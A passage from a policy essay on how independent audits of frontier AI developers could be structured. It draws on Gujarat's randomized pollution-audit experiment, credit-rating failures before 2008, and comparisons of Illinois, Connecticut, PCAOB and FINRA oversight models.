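- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The better half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the worst quarter 35,000.

The researchers also made surprise checks on plants that had stayed under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93 percent of these plants met the limit for particulate matter, the soot and dust in smoke, but the checks found that 59 percent exceeded it. Auditors had placed 73 percent of the readings just below the limit, where they would look plausible and attract little attention. Only 19 percent of the checked readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the audit readings falsely showed compliance.

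Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the drop. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower, or about a fifth of the usual spread in readings. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

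The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Funds raised for the study paid for the central pool, so the results don't show how factories would have reacted to a compulsory fee. Nine in ten plants made textiles, and their smoke and wastewater are much easier to measure than the risk that an AI model will help someone build a weapon. A second team can repeat a pollution reading, but it may disagree with the first team about what a model's test result means.

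Gujarat's board kept some of the changes. In 2015 it issued guidelines that require random assignment, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. It also adopted a predetermined fee, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the experiment.

The result depended on the board, which regularly punished factories and, in the year before the study, had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of them. Because the board might act on an honest report, the worst polluters had a reason to clean up. If the legislature had stopped the board from issuing penalties, factories would have had much less reason to respond, even to equally accurate audits.

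### Ratings before the 2008 crisis

Credit-rating agencies show how bad incentives can undermine outside checks. These private companies grade how likely a borrower is to repay, and government rules relied on their grades. The banks that created mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies, and a bank that didn't get the top grade from one could go to another. The commission Congress set up to investigate the financial crisis found that Moody's gave its top grade to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of the securities that received that grade in 2006.

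Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite suggest that the payment system contributes to inaccurate ratings. One found that an agency's internal monitoring team judged complex debt more accurately than the team that dealt with clients. The other compared an agency paid by borrowers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings differed more where the borrower-paid agency had more business at stake. Ratings can also go wrong for innocent reasons, and many investors who paid for their own research misjudged the housing market too.

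In May 2010, the Senate voted 64 to 35 for a plan by Al Franken of Minnesota to have a board assign a rating agency to each new complex security, much as the lottery in Gujarat assigned auditors. Negotiators on Dodd-Frank replaced the plan with a study, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) never adopted the assignment system. The rating industry opposed the plan, and critics feared that agencies with guaranteed work would have no reason to improve. Companies benefit from choosing who examines them, and they will oppose attempts to take that choice away.

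### Who supervises the auditors?

Illinois has adopted few of Gujarat's changes. Its act bars developers from tying an auditor's pay to the audit's result, and bars financial interests between the developer and the auditor. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can hire a different one next year, so an auditor who wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient.

| System | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor's work |
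|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat before the experiment | The factory | The factory | The board, rarely |
| Gujarat during the experiment | A lottery | A central pool | Engineering colleges, for 20 percent of readings |
| Illinois from 2028 | The developer | The developer | Nobody routinely |
| Connecticut pilot | The developer, from up to five approved bodies | The act doesn't specify | The consumer department, which can withdraw approval |
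| Proposed federal clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | A fund from voluntary industry fees | The clearinghouse |

The last row comes from the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), which proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect the fees and assign the audits, so that auditors would not depend on their clients for work. But developers could decline to join, and those with the most to hide would have the most reason to decline. A federal clearinghouse would also be vulnerable to the same riders and firings as the agencies it is meant to supplement.

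Kalkar and colleagues would make the fees compulsory. They would also separate the body that approves auditors from the fund that assigns and pays them, and keep a reserve to pay for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original auditor could veto. An auditor that couldn't get the information it needed would have to report that it lacked the evidence to decide, so a company couldn't pass by withholding documents.

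Proposals for outside AI auditors take as their main model the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 to supervise the firms that audit public companies. Its money comes from compulsory fees on those companies and on brokers, so the appropriations committees can't cut its funding. In 2025 the House nevertheless voted to abolish it and give its work to the SEC, in the same budget bill that cut the CFPB's funding. The Senate's parliamentarian advised that the provision broke the budget rules, and the board survived. Within weeks its chair left at the request of the SEC's new chairman. Compulsory fees can protect a supervisor's budget, but they don't prevent its leaders from being removed or the body from being abolished.

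Other proposals would give an industry body more power. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organization that, under the SEC's supervision, writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them and can expel them from the business. Some AI companies and lawmakers want something similar for AI. In *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Frazier (2026) argues that such a body wouldn't stay private for long. Congress gave the SEC only reserve powers over the stock exchanges in 1934, but greatly expanded those powers in 1975 after self-regulation had left gaps.

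The courts push in the same direction, because the Constitution limits how much coercive power Congress can give a private body. In a 2024 case, a federal appeals court concluded that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private AI regulator that could block a model's release would face the same objection. It might be unconstitutional without close supervision, but that supervision would remove much of the speed that was the reason for creating it.

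Frazier would divide the job among small specialist bodies, such as one for cyberattacks and another for biological risks, each under an agency that already knows the field. The government would still decide whether to punish a company or stop a release. With the job divided, a rider against one body would leave the others working. But each body would be only as strong as its parent agency.

### What a scattered system costs

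So far, state frontier AI laws mostly don't conflict, because Illinois copied its definitions and thresholds closely from California and New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the three states' laws as an effective national standard, and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill. The usual complaint that state laws conflict will have more force if later states copy less faithfully. Illinois accepted the case for uniform rules within its borders, since the act forbids its cities to regulate frontier models.

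Duplication is a more immediate problem. Illinois and New York will each charge large developers for the cost of running their laws, and every additional audit needs people who understand these systems. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of evaluators who overlap heavily with the companies' staff and contractors. Many have worked together and think about AI risk in similar ways, so hiring more firms from the same circle may add less independence than it seems. As a sensible first step toward reducing the expense, Connecticut has ordered a study of whether states could recognize one another's verification schemes.

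Dividing oversight among states, courts and auditors also weakens accountability. If the Illinois attorney general forces a developer to change a model, the change may reach users in every state, although only Illinois voters chose the attorney general, and nobody elects the auditors. When several bodies share a task, each can assume that another has found the problem, and after an accident each can blame the others. A weak audit may do harm, because a developer can use it to reassure customers and legislators. Wilf-Townsend concedes that a badly designed system of private auditors could easily be worse than a well-designed public agency.

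States, courts and outside auditors may also fail together as backups, because Congress can change the rules for several of them in one bill. The June 2026 draft combined federal licensing of auditors, limits on lawsuits against them and preemption of some state laws.
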